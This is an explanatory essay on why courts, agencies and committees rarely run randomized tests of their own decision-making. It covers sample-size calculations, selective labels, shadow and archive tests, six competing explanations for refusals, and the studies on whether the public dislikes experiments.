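# Why organizations avoid randomized evaluation of their own high-stakes judgment

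## Judgment processes and what it takes to test one

Courts, hospitals, police forces, intelligence agencies and aid agencies rely on human judgment for serious decisions, such as whom to release, which patient to operate on and which project to fund. They seldom compare their established ways of making these decisions with an alternative. Researchers have sometimes proposed such comparisons, but organizations have often declined them or stopped them partway. Explanations range from wounded pride to sound statistical reasons, and it is hard to choose among them without knowing what a test would involve.

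Suppose a committee approves or rejects twenty serious proposals a year. Its members read the file, question the applicant, argue and vote. After ten years they have made two hundred decisions, and some projects have gone well and a few badly. How could they know whether their method works, or whether another, such as using a scoring sheet or voting before the discussion, would have done better?

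### The basic terms

The committee's routine is a *judgment process*, a procedure an organization uses to reach a decision that rests on human assessment, such as a review panel, an analytic method or an interview. To score one, the committee needs *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer or an agreed measure of a good outcome. A weather forecaster gets it the next morning, but a committee that funds ten-year projects waits a decade, and its members may still disagree about whether a project succeeded.

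Even when a case clearly succeeds, the decision may not have caused the success. *The Access to Justice Lab* (2017), an article in the Harvard Law School magazine *The Practice*, distinguishes between doing a client good and something good happening to the client. Lawyers see only the people they take on, so their daily work does not show them how those people would have fared without their help. This missing comparison is the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened to the same case under a different decision or procedure.

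Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, but a *randomized evaluation* approximates one by randomly assigning cases to one of two procedures. The two groups then differ only in the procedure and by chance. Chance differences tend to shrink as the number of cases grows, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the procedure.

### Testing the service and testing the choice

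A hospital does not test its doctors' judgment by prescribing only drugs proven in trials. The trials show that a drug works in the kind of patient the researchers enrolled, but not whether the hospital's doctors prescribe it to the right patients. Likewise, an aid agency can run an excellent experiment on cash grants and learn nothing about how well its panel chooses the districts that receive them.

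One study design separates the two. The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017) describes an Access to Justice Lab study of lawyers who help victims of intimate partner violence. The Lab is a Harvard group that runs trials in the legal system. There are too few lawyers to represent everyone, so a lawyer interviews each victim and judges whether that person needs full representation or could manage with self-help materials. A coin flip then decides whether the lawyer's choice stands. If it does not, a second flip assigns representation or materials.

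Comparing the two groups from the second flip measures the effect of representation. Comparing the people whom lawyers sorted with the people sorted by coin flip measures the value of the lawyers' judgment, provided both methods give representation to about the same share of people. Representation might help a great deal even if lawyers do no better than chance at identifying who needs it.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

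An organization that wants to score its past decisions usually doesn't know what would have happened had it decided differently. Bail is the standard example. A judge finds out whether a released defendant reoffends or skips court, but never whether a detained defendant could have been released safely. As a result, only the judge's mistakes of leniency come to light and end up in the newspaper.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave this difficulty its name. Labels are selective when an organization sees outcomes only for the cases it chose to act on. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the examples of lenders, who see repayment only on loans they made, and employers, who see job performance only from people they hired. Similarly, the proposal committee can count its failed projects but not the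 good ones it rejected, so a committee that rejected nearly everything could appear to have an excellent record.

Randomization gets around part of this, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows for bail. Suppose a court randomly assigns 1,000 defendants to the old procedure and 1,000 to a new one. About the same number of people in each group would behave well if released. Call that unknown number $G$. Judges using the old procedure release 600 people who then behave well, and judges using the new one release 650. The old procedure therefore wrongly detained $G - 600$ people and the new one $G - 650$. The court can't know either figure, but the difference is about 50 whatever $G$ is. It can also count the released defendants who went on to offend in each group and compare the totals. Together, the two differences show which procedure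 makes fewer mistakes, and by how much.

The method assumes that the new procedure affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It also defines a correct decision by what the defendant would do if released, which overlooks people who would offend whatever the judge decided. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They applied the method to a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge chose between cash bail and release on a signature and saw a computed risk score in about half of the cases. Across the 1,891 cases in the data, the score did not change the judge's rate of wrong decisions. The proposal committee would need more than ninety years to decide 1,891 proposals.

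### How many decisions a test needs

*Statistical power* is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if the difference is real. Researchers conventionally ask for 80%. They also fix the risk of a false alarm, usually at 5%: if the two procedures were equally good, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, a guide for heart surgeons, give a standard approximation for the number of cases in each group:

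$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of correct decisions under the two procedures, $\bar p$ is their average, and 1.96 and 0.842 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. Suppose the committee's present method gets 70% of proposals right and a better one would get 80%, which is a large gain. The numerator is then about 2.93 and the denominator 0.01, so the trial needs 294 decisions in each group, or 588 in all. At twenty decisions a year, it would take about 29 years.

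If the committee stopped the trial after five years, with fifty decisions in each group, it would have roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting the improvement. It would most likely report no significant difference, and a member who disliked the new method could cite that result as evidence against it. These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that someone eventually learns the right answer in every case.

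Much of the cost comes from giving each procedure different cases. Some of the 294 proposals in one group will be easier than those in the other, and the test needs numbers to average that out. If both procedures judge the same proposals, the difficulty cancels. All the information then sits in the cases where one procedure is right and the other wrong. Say the new method alone is right on 15% of proposals and the old one alone on 5%, so that the new one still leads by ten points. SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives a formula for this paired design, published by Connor in 1987:

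$$N = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.15+0.05} + 0.842\sqrt{0.15+0.05-(0.15-0.05)^2}\right)^2}{(0.15-0.05)^2}$$

This works out to about 155 cases. One method would be right and the other wrong in only about 31 of them, and the new method would be right in about 23 of those.

| Comparison | Decisions needed | Years at twenty a year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cases, 70% against 75% correct | about 2,500 | 125 |
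| Separate cases, 70% against 80% | 588 | 29 |
| Separate cases, 70% against 90% | 124 | 6 |
| Same cases, 70% against 80%, mistakes unrelated | 296 | 15 |
| Same cases, 70% against 80%, one alone right on 15% and 5% | 155 | 8 |

The number of cases saved depends on how much the methods overlap. Comparing two procedures takes almost twice as many cases when their mistakes are unrelated as when they mostly agree. Halving the expected gain quadruples the required sample, as the table shows and Hickey and colleagues point out. Other factors also reduce power, such as low take-up, when few of the people offered a service use it. When a study cannot reach its required sample, Hickey and colleagues suggest remedies that include pooling cases with other centers. For the committee, that would mean finding similar committees elsewhere.

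### Using the archive

Eight years is still a long wait, but the committee may already have the 155 cases among its old proposals. Members who do not know how those proposals turned out can judge them by the new method in a few weeks, and the committee can compare their judgments with the original ones.

If an archive records outcomes only for approved projects, a problem known as selective labels, testing a new method on it can show how many failures the method would have caught and how many successes it would have rejected. The test can't show whether the method would have approved good proposals that the old one turned down. An archive can fully substitute for a trial only where the outcome becomes known regardless of the decision. Forecasts, for instance, usually prove right or wrong whatever their readers do about them.

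Human judgment is also harder to retest on past cases than software. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that an algorithm can run on any old case whose inputs survive, but nobody can observe how a loan officer who decided a case with assistance would have decided the same case without it. People also notice things that no file records. A new panel reading an old proposal has not met the applicant, so a test on archived cases gives the new method less information than the old one had.

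### Tests on live cases

In a *shadow test*, the organization runs a second procedure on current cases without acting on its verdicts, then compares the two procedures. This removes most ethical objections because no case turns out differently. The test shows how often the procedures disagree and on what sort of case, which is useful to know before paying for a trial. If they agree on 98% of proposals, the choice between them hardly matters.

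A shadow test, like the archive, lacks outcomes for cases the existing procedure turned down. D'Amour once advised a microlender that wanted to compare a predictive system with its human loan officers. When the officers had approved a loan that the system would have refused, the company could see whether the borrower repaid. When the officers had refused a loan that the system would have made, there was no repayment record to check. A shadow test can therefore show that a more cautious procedure is better, but it can hardly ever show that a bolder one is. It also doesn't show how staff would behave if the second procedure's decisions took effect.

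Medicine has a design that fills the gap while leaving few decisions to chance. *Randomized test-treatment studies with an outlook on adaptive designs* (Hot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2021) describes trials in which every patient undergoes two diagnostic tests, and doctors follow a randomly chosen result only when the two conflict. In the committee's case, all twenty proposals would be judged by both methods. If the methods disagreed on four, a coin toss would decide each of those. On average, two of the four would go ahead, and the committee would see the outcomes of proposals that one method would have rejected. The committee would keep its ordinary verdict on the other sixteen. The drawback is that the people running a contested project may learn that it was contested and treat it differently.

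In a variant that Hot and colleagues call random disclosure, both procedures run on every case, but the decision-makers see only one result, chosen at random. Hot and colleagues contrast both designs with the classical trial, in which each patient follows a single path from test to treatment. The classical trial measures the outcomes patients ultimately care about. But when it finds no difference, researchers cannot tell whether the test was poor, doctors ignored a good test, or the treatment did not work.

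A *seeded test* is another way to get ground truth. It mixes cases with known answers into the ordinary workload and counts how many the procedure gets right. This measures both kinds of mistake, including the wrongful rejections that selective labels hide, and it needs no second procedure. It suits high-volume work with similar cases, such as laboratory samples. It works poorly for the committee, because an invented proposal with a certain answer is likely to be an easy one, and a member who telephones the applicant will find that the applicant doesn't exist. Small tests are also imprecise. The margin of error on a measured rate is at worst about $1/\sqrt{n}$, by a rule of thumb in Hickey and colleagues' guide, so 25 planted cases could leave the error rate uncertain by twenty points either way.

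*Duplicate panels* can test judgment even when the right answers are unknown. Two panels judge the same cases by the same method without consulting each other, as some academic conferences have arranged for their own peer review. This measures consistency. Agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, since both panels may share a prejudice, but when they disagree on a yes-or-no case, one of them must be wrong. If they differ on 30% of such cases, their error rates must average at least 15%.

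A *process audit* checks that the prescribed steps took place, for example that members declared their interests and that the file contains two outside reviews. Audits are cheap, can cover every case every year, and catch carelessness and favoritism. But a committee can follow every step and still choose no better than chance.

### Who describes the refusals

Most of the evidence on why organizations avoid these tests comes from researchers who wanted to run them, so it is biased. The lead article on the Access to Justice Lab, for example, lists the obstacles to trials in law as a lack of willpower, lawyers' high regard for their own judgment, and ignorance of how to run a trial. It draws on an article that Jim Greiner, the Harvard professor who leads the Lab, wrote with Andrea Matthews. Chris Griffin, then the Lab's research director, told The Practice that people in the legal system may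 be "resistant to the very idea" of evaluation. He may be right, but the officials who refused trials seldom published their side, and researchers' accounts can make sensible reasons look like excuses.

Nobody seems to have counted, across fields, how often organizations agree when researchers ask them to take part in a randomized evaluation. Refusals that led to a quarrel get written up, but those that ended with an unanswered email do not. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Review of Recent Pilot, Demonstration, Research, and Evaluation Initiatives* (2003) describes a large experiment on federal job training in the late 1980s. The experiment tested the training, not anyone's judgment. Its design called for a random selection of local sites, but the researchers ended up with sixteen, which were all the areas willing to join. To judge how willing areas were in general, we would also need to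 know how many the researchers approached.

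## Six explanations for why testing is avoided

A researcher whose proposal gets no answer has to guess why, and the guess tends to match the researcher's opinion of the organization. Scholars looking for a general pattern have offered six explanations. The explanations are compatible, and most refusals probably have more than one cause. But they have different implications for where testing will occur, so evidence can count against any of them.

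### Self-protection

In the best-known account, *Reforms as Experiments*, the psychologist Campbell (1969) wrote that "there is safety under the cloak of ignorance." He was discussing American social programs that officials had promoted as though they were certain to succeed. Such programs seldom bring large improvements, so an honest evaluation would probably embarrass the people who ran them. Evaluation data can also help anyone who wants to show that the office is wasteful or dishonest.

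He called administrators in this position "trapped" and offered them mock advice. They should start the program in the worst year and place, since things will probably improve by themselves, and collect testimonials from grateful clients. They should also compare people who finished a training course with people who dropped out, and credit the course with the difference.

Officials can innocently credit a policy with an improvement that is partly due to chance. Connecticut had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955, and its governor, Abraham Ribicoff, cracked down on speeding. When deaths fell to 284 the next year, he announced that the program had saved 40 lives. But deaths usually fall after a record year, whatever the government does. After looking at a longer run of years and at neighboring states, Campbell concluded that the crackdown had some effect but that chance explained part of the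 drop.

Campbell's remedy was for politicians to commit to solving a problem instead of to a particular solution. An official who promises to try one policy for five years, and then another if nothing improves, can politically survive the failure of the first. Campbell also wanted a moratorium on research that evaluates particular administrators, because he expected people whose own performance was being judged to sabotage the measurements.

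That second proposal is hard to apply to judgment. An official can run a job-training program that fails and still be a good official. But when the procedure is a panel reading files, testing it is very nearly testing the panel. If Campbell was right about administrators, we should expect organizations to resist tests of how they make choices more than tests of the programs they deliver.

### Pritchett's model of the advocate

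Pritchett (2002), in *It pays to be ignorant*, built a formal model of this behavior after a dozen years at the World Bank. The model centers on an advocate who promotes a program much as an entrepreneur promotes a product and wants the largest possible budget for it.

The advocate needs support from three groups. Core supporters ask for little proof, because they are generous or have a stake in the program, such as a contract to deliver it. The general public has to give up some of its own money and wants more in return. Hard-headed economists accept only rigorous trials as evidence.

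The advocate can spend a limited budget on a rigorous trial, or on a small pilot followed by publicity. The better choice depends on how well the advocate privately expects the program to work and on how generous the public is. Vaccination does so much good per dollar that a trial wins over the economists without losing anyone else. Most programs do some good, but less than the publicity implies. A trial would lower the public's estimate to the true effect. If people are not very generous, that effect is too small to win their support, so the advocate does better with the pilot and publicity.

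Advocates of different aid programs also learn not to criticize one another's programs, because anyone who leaks a rival's bad result invites retaliation. Instead, they agree in public that aid works and needs more money.

A made-up example shows the incentive. Suppose an untested claim wins a program 60% support. A trial has a one-third chance of confirming the claim, which leaves support at 60%. Otherwise support falls to 30%. Expected support after a trial is

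$$\tfrac13 \times 60 + \tfrac23 \times 30 = 40,$$

so an advocate who cares about support declines the trial. In this example a trial could never pay, however good the program, because a confirmed claim wins no more support than an untested one. If confirmation raised support to 90%, the expected figure would be 50%, which is still too low. The advocate would need a better-than-even chance of success before a trial made sense.

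The twenty-point loss arises because the public believes the claim more than the advocate does. If the public knew that the claim had only a one-third chance of holding up, support would already be around 40%, and a trial would not lower it on average. The model therefore fails when funders already discount untested claims. If they gave an untested program only 35% support, the same trial would raise expected support to 40%, and the advocate should ask for one.

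Duflo and Kremer (2003), two economists who run randomized trials of aid programs, describe how advocates can have little reason to test even when funders discount their claims. Advocates pick the most flattering study available, and policymakers know it, so they might treat a claimed return of 100% as 10%. Suppose a randomized trial finds a return of 25%. Advocates have little use for it when they can find a higher estimate elsewhere, and policymakers who can't tell a good study from a bad one will discount it like the rest. If they divide every claim by ten, they will treat the tested program's return as 2.5% and the exaggerated return of its rival as 10%. So discounting encourages testing only if funders can also recognize a sound test.

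Refusing a trial doesn't prove that the advocate has private doubts, either. Small trials often miss real improvements. The proposal committee's five-year trial would have missed one about four times in five. Suppose a program's trial is equally weak, and the advocate is certain that the program works. If the public takes "no significant difference" to mean failure, expected support after the trial is only 36%.

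Some evidence goes against the premise that programs lose funding after bad results. Michelle Rao, an economist at the London School of Economics, matched 128 program evaluations to later government spending on the same programs. VoxDev reports that spending had no relationship to the findings, even though governments had collaborated on more than half of the evaluations. Rao suggests that the timeliness of results may be an overlooked factor. Her finding makes the fear of budget cuts look exaggerated, but it covers only programs that someone had agreed to evaluate. On Pritchett's account, the most nervous advocates would have kept their programs out of the sample.

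Good results may not help much either. In *More evidence won't save development*, written after the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, Moss doubts that pushing for more randomized trials is the way to rebuild political support for aid. If a good result wins little support, an advocate has even less reason to risk a trial.

People who promote trials have the same incentives. Pritchett called the success of the randomized trial movement "entirely faith-based" in a message for the tenth birthday of the Poverty Action Lab, a center that promotes randomized trials of aid programs. Blattman reposted the passage in *Lant Pritchett’s fondest 10th birthday wishes to the Poverty Action Lab*. Donors had paid for trials because they were promised that rigorous evidence would lead to better policies, and Pritchett complained that they had taken this promise on trust.

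If organizations avoid testing to protect themselves, they would refuse it even when scoring is easy and there are many cases. An agency that has thousands of past decisions with known outcomes but still won't compare two methods is behaving as Campbell and Pritchett would expect.

### No agreed ground truth

Organizations can argue, more respectably, that nobody can score their decisions. A parole board weighs public safety against mercy and the chance of reform. Any single score would fix in advance how much each of these counts, which the board has to decide case by case.

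Experienced staff also dislike the idea that only measured outcomes count as knowledge. A writer on the blog of the charity Oxfam complained that decades of experience were "often written off as 'opinion.'" Pritchett (2013), in slides for a talk, argued that a program may work when one organization runs it and fail when another does, even in the same country. A rigorous result from elsewhere can therefore predict local effects less accurately than a simple local comparison. He proposed that staff try out variations of a program and learn as they go.

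The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argue in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony* (1977) that organizations partly create their own ambiguity. In their account, American schools once gave fairly specific training that people judged by strict standards of efficiency. Later the schools offered vaguer services, which people judged by whether they had the right certification. Outsiders have less right to inspect a vague product. A lack of ground truth may therefore be a result of avoiding tests as well as a reason for it.

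If a lack of ground truth is the real obstacle, testing should spread as outcomes become possible to score, and organizations should also be willing to run duplicate panels, which don't require known right answers.

### Too few decisions

Some decisions are too rare to test with a randomized trial. Duflo and Kremer give central bank independence as an example of a policy that such trials can't evaluate. They also think that requiring an impact evaluation of every project would be counterproductive, because a badly designed one costs money, damages credibility, and teaches almost nothing. A committee that makes twenty decisions a year can fairly make the same argument about evaluating its own judgment.

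Campbell suggested a way to measure the effect of scholarships when each committee gives out only a few. Each committee would rank its twenty or so candidates and give awards to the top few. Researchers could then pool candidates from all the committees by their position relative to the cutoff, such as second above or third below. A sudden jump in later success at the cutoff would measure the effect of the award.

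Campbell was interested in the jump, but the same data could test the committees' judgment. If losing candidates near the cutoff did better in later life than those far below it, the committees could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones. If the losers' later success was unrelated to their rank, the committees probably could not. The main extra work is keeping records on the losers as carefully as on the winners.

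If organizations avoid testing because they make too few similar decisions, testing should be common among those that make thousands, and smaller organizations should be willing to pool their cases when someone offers to organize it.

### Moral objection to letting chance decide

Some people refuse because they think it is wrong to make a serious decision at random. On this view, a doctor or caseworker owes each person their best judgment, and random assignment withholds it. The objection is weaker under *equipoise*, when an individual or a profession has real uncertainty about which of two options is better. But people who have spent a career learning to tell who needs help seldom doubt that they can.

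The economist Angus Deaton argues in The India Forum's *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* (2019) that randomized trials are useful but not a gold standard, and that some raise serious ethical concerns. Members of the public may dislike experiments more generally. Psychologists use the term *experiment aversion* for rating an experiment that compares two policies as worse than imposing either policy on everyone.

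Campbell thought that scarcity removes much of the moral objection to randomized trials. His example was the trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine, in which some children received a placebo injection. He wrote that nobody could have justified the placebo group if there had been enough vaccine for everyone. But there was so little that most children would have gone without it that year anyway. A lottery was a fair way to share it out, and it let researchers learn whether the vaccine worked. The usual alternative was to let doctors hand out a new drug as they saw fit, which Campbell pointed out favored the patients who pressed their claims hardest, who were mostly well off.

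He also proposed milder designs. An organization can randomize only the candidates who are nearly tied at the cutoff. If it has to introduce a reform in stages, it can draw lots to decide which offices go first. Duflo and Kremer recommend the same for aid programs, most of which reach people in stages anyway.

If the objection is moral, we would therefore expect people to accept lotteries under scarcity. That is reasonable for tests of a service but less so for tests of judgment. When a legal aid office can represent only a third of its applicants, its lawyers may feel that choosing the right third matters even more, and that a lottery would discard the skill they are most proud of. A better test of the moral explanation is whether an organization accepts a shadow test or a study of old cases. Neither decides anyone's case by chance, so someone who objects only to randomization has no reason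 to refuse them.

### Legitimacy

An organization may use a procedure partly to show that it is careful, and testing the results could discredit the procedure even if all the staff are competent. Meyer and Rowan make this argument most fully.

Meyer and Rowan start with organizations such as schools and government offices, whose output is hard for outsiders to judge. These organizations therefore survive by having what people expect of them, such as qualified staff, recognized procedures and the right departments. Daily work often departs from the official procedure, because general rules fit particular cases badly, and close inspection would record these departures. So managers leave professionals alone, avoid data on performance and keep goals vague ("Hospitals treat, not cure, patients"). Meyer and Rowan call this *decoupling*. Inspections still take place, but they become ceremonial.

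In Meyer and Rowan's account, staff who assume that their colleagues act in good faith find informal ways to get difficult work done, and an inspection signals that someone doubts them. Meyer and Rowan think this good faith may even be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. Boards, accreditors and government agencies also accept credentials at face value. Meyer and Rowan don't accuse anyone of fraud, and they take no position on whether the arrangement is good for society overall.

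A defender of court hearings could also argue that a hearing shows people that someone has listened to them, which may help them accept a decision they dislike. A trial that compared hearings with a cheaper procedure on accuracy alone would miss this benefit, and a poor result might destroy it.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky came to a similar view in his 1972 essay "The Self-Evaluating Organization." He began by thinking it was bad that organizations don't evaluate themselves and ended up wondering why any of them do. He thought evaluation conflicts with what organizations need, because an evaluator has to be willing to abandon a program, or even a goal, when the evidence turns against it, while an organization depends on commitment to its programs and the people it serves. He recommended only a little more evaluation.

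*Toward the Self-Evaluating Organization* (Boyne, Gould-Williams and colleagues, 2004) was the first statistical test of the ideas in Wildavsky's essay. Six factors taken from the essay explained 46% of the variation in how much public organizations evaluated themselves. Organizations evaluated themselves more when leaders supported it and employees took part, and less when many of their units were evaluating at once. The importance of leaders suggests that a determined manager can overcome some of the conflict Wildavsky described. But self-evaluation includes many activities that are less rigorous than a randomized evaluation.

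The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to strict rules and figures largely when powerful outsiders distrust them, whereas a secure profession can rely on its own judgment. If so, organizations will start to measure results after a scandal or a political attack, and seldom out of curiosity. Numbers can also be ceremonial, like the economic analyses Meyer and Rowan mention, which reassure investors although nobody may read or believe them.

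The legitimacy explanation predicts that organizations will audit their procedures but not their outcomes. This pattern alone is weak evidence, because an organization that can't find out whether its judgments were right can audit only its procedures. Stronger evidence comes from organizations that have outcome data and still audit only their procedures.

### Nobody's job

The most mundane explanation is that testing takes work and nobody has the job of doing it. Duflo and Kremer cite this as one reason international agencies run so few randomized trials. A trial's findings are also a public good, which anyone can use whether or not they helped pay for it. An agency that tests a scholarship program in Bangladesh bears the whole cost, while officials in India and Senegal share the benefit.

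A contributor to Boston Review describes how this works inside aid agencies, drawing on a working group at the Center for Global Development, a research institute. Agencies long measured performance mainly by how many projects they launched and how much money they spent. Few managers will delay a launch to collect baseline data, and money set aside for evaluation is often spent on the project itself.

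Organizations can avoid testing without fear or bad faith. In *Making Aid Work*, Banerjee describes an attempt to get relief organizations in Pakistan to fill out forms. A leading Pakistani charity filled out none, and the United Nations team filled out a few. The army rejected the idea for several days before agreeing that it was a good one. Banerjee accepts that everyone was trying to help and calls the problem "institutional laziness," noting that filling out a form is less gratifying than handing out aid.

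Hiring one person can sometimes make a difference. Results for America (2018), which promotes the use of evidence in government, describes a policy manager hired to work inside Zambia's education ministry. The manager helped officials understand and budget for a teaching method that had worked in India, and monitor how schools carried it out. The job was to apply evidence rather than produce it, but lack of time was the obstacle there too.

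If this explanation is right, organizations should test wherever an outsider pays for testing or requires it. Some of the history fits, including two cases from Duflo and Kremer. ICS, a charity working in Kenya, was keen to have trials of its programs, and the World Bank, the U.S. National Institutes of Health and others paid for the deworming trials. The Indian education charity Pratham sought researchers to evaluate its work, and a large bank helped pay. Both cases also show that some organizations will test their own programs despite the risk of a bad result.

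India's District Primary Education Program fits less well. It had the World Bank's backing and a stated commitment to careful evaluation, and it produced large amounts of data and numerous reports. But it collected data only in the districts that took part, so nobody could compare them with the rest. Outsiders who pay for evaluation may get reports that can't show whether a program worked, which is closer to what Meyer and Rowan would predict.

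Money may also matter less than the explanation suggests. *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments*, a history of American welfare trials from 1970 to the early 2000s, describes an early belief that trials were possible only if states and local offices had strong financial incentives to take part. That belief proved wrong. This leaves requirements as the more important half of the prediction, but requirements can serve political ends. Meyer and Rowan observed that the U.S. federal government paid for evaluations of social services that it only partly controlled and usually did not evaluate its own programs. They thought the purpose was partly to weaken the state and local authorities in charge, so officials who resist such an evaluation may be right about its purpose.

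### Telling the explanations apart

A single refusal usually fits several of these explanations. Researchers can learn more by removing one obstacle at a time and seeing whether the organization then agrees to be tested.

| Explanation | Offer that should win agreement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protection | Results that stay private | The organization publishes tests that put its own budget at risk |
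| No ground truth | A measure of success that staff accept | Refusals continue after staff have accepted a measure |
| Too few decisions | Pooling with similar organizations | Refusals are just as common where cases run into the thousands |
| Moral objection | A shadow test, or a lottery for scarce places | The organization refuses tests that change nobody's treatment |
| Legitimacy | An audit of the steps | The organization checks its own conclusions without pressure to do so |
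| Nobody's job | An outsider who pays and does the work | The organization turns down a free test that needs no staff time |

Suppose the committee that decides twenty proposals a year says it has too few cases for a test, and a researcher finds ten similar committees willing to pool theirs. The members then say a lottery would be unfair to applicants, so the researcher proposes a shadow test. They say they have no time, so the researcher offers to do the work. If they still refuse, and they agree on what a successful project looks like, the most likely remaining explanations are self-protection and legitimacy.

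Fear of losing funding and the need to believe in the procedure are the hardest explanations to separate, because both make people avoid bad news. Offering to show the results only to the committee might distinguish them. Members who fear for their budget could accept, since no funder would find out, but members whose work depends on believing in the procedure would still have reason to refuse.

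## Whether people object to experiments as such

Some organizations have no objection to a trial themselves but decline it because they expect a public outcry. Pearson Education, which sells teaching software, faced one in 2018, when newspapers reported that it had randomly given schools one of three versions of a program. Two versions showed students encouraging messages and the third showed none. Critics condemned the company, though apparently nobody had complained about the earlier software, which had no such messages. The students who saw no messages attempted more problems than those who did.

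*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of whether such reactions are common, with 5,873 participants, most of them Americans recruited online. Each participant read a short story about one decision and rated that decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), so nobody compared the options side by side.

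### The hospital checklist

In the first story, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections from catheters and thinks a checklist of standard precautions might help. Some participants read that the director would print the checklist on the back of every doctor's ID badge. Others read that the director would hang a poster of it in every room where doctors do the procedure. The rest read that the director would run an experiment, randomly assigning patients to a doctor with the badge or a room with the poster.

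The badge averaged 3.93 and the poster 4.35, but the experiment averaged 2.74, below the midpoint of the scale. Some participants also read that after a year the director would treat every patient in whichever way had the highest survival rate, but this made almost no difference to their ratings.

The stories covered nine domains. Participants also rated experiments lower than policies in the stories about blood pressure drugs, genetic testing, self-driving cars, retirement plans, recruiting health workers, relieving poverty and teachers' well-being, though the gap was usually smaller outside medicine. In the ninth domain, basic income, they rated the experiment about the same as the policies.

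Meyer and colleagues asked participants to explain their ratings and sorted the answers from four of the studies. Of those who read about an experiment, 18% complained that nobody had asked or told the patients, and 24% objected to "playing with lives," treating people as guinea pigs or otherwise experimenting on them. Hardly anyone who read about a policy raised either complaint, although the director in those stories had not asked the patients either and knew no more about what would work. Few people objected to the use of chance. In one story, patients at a walk-in clinic already got one drug or the other depending on which doctor was free. Making the policies as random as the experiment shrank the gap in ratings between them by about 30%.

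### Disliking the experiment or disliking a policy

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected that these averages can't show that anyone dislikes experiments. Suppose half the raters give policy A a 5 and policy B a 2, and the other half do the reverse. Both policies average 3.5. If each person rates the experiment the same as the policy she likes less, because some people will get that policy, the experiment averages 2 even though nobody dislikes experimenting.

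The size of the effect depends on how far apart each person's two ratings are. For ratings $a$ and $b$,

$$\min(a,b) = \frac{a+b}{2} - \frac{|a-b|}{2},$$

so the average rating of people's less-liked policy falls below the average of the two policies by half the typical gap. In the example the gap is 3, and $3.5 - 1.5 = 2$.

Meyer and colleagues' participants each rated one decision, so their data could not show which policy a given person liked less. Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the average rating of people's less-liked policy in seven of the nine domains. They asked 99 new people to rate both policies in each story, measured the correlation between the two ratings, and used it to pair ratings from the original data. The less-liked policy then averaged 3.44 and the experiment 3.48, so the apparent aversion to experiments disappeared. Assuming a stronger correlation raises the less-liked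 policy's average to 3.51, slightly above the experiment's.

The three researchers had already reached the same view in their own work on companies, *Critical Condition* (2020). In six studies, people accepted an experiment whenever they accepted all the policies in it, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and lack of consent. When they objected to one of the policies, they also objected to the experiment, but less strongly. If so, an organization could avoid most objections by leaving unacceptable policies out of its trials. Dietvorst and colleagues gave the example of OkCupid, a dating website that misled customers about how well they matched a potential date, which people would object to even outside an experiment.

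The reanalysis left out the checklist and blood pressure drug stories, where the gap was too large for this explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues argued that those two stories were flawed. In the checklist story, someone who reads only about the poster sees a director doing something helpful, while someone who reads about the experiment sees a director who knows two cheap ways to prevent deaths and gives each patient only one, for no stated reason. In the drug story, only the experimental version shows a doctor who is unsure what to prescribe and who may be running a trial without oversight.

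### Asking each person about all three options

Meyer's team replied in a 2019 letter that people really are sometimes averse to experiments. They also objected to calling the reanalysis a "correction" because, in their view, it had mixed new data with old to reach a different conclusion. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) provided more informative evidence in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*. They had 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment, then compared each person's rating of the experiment with their rating of the policy they liked less.

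| Story | Average of the two policies | Each person's less-liked policy | Experiment | Rated experiment below both policies | Ranked experiment best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 3.99 | 3.63 | 3.33 | 37% | 37% |
| Drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.95 | 3.86 | 3.47 | 40% | 59% |
| Genetic testing | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.17 | 46% | 23% |
| Retirement plans | 4.09 | 3.77 | 3.36 | 42% | 34% |
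| Self-driving cars | 3.80 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 22% | 42% |

In four of the five stories, the experiment still scored 0.3 to 0.5 points lower than the less-liked policy. Dietvorst and colleagues were partly right, since dislike of one policy accounts for about two-fifths of the experiment's shortfall in those four stories and all of it in the fifth, which is about self-driving cars.

The new design did not address the complaint about the checklist and drug stories, as Dietvorst and colleagues had predicted. But the aversion also appeared for genetic testing and retirement plans, two of the domains where their reanalysis had found none. The context of the question matters, since the average rating of the genetic testing experiment was 3.60 when people saw it alone and 3.17 when they saw it beside the two policies.

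At the walk-in clinic, the experiment had the lowest average rating, yet 59% of people ranked it the best of the three options. A large minority disliked it strongly, which pulled the average down.

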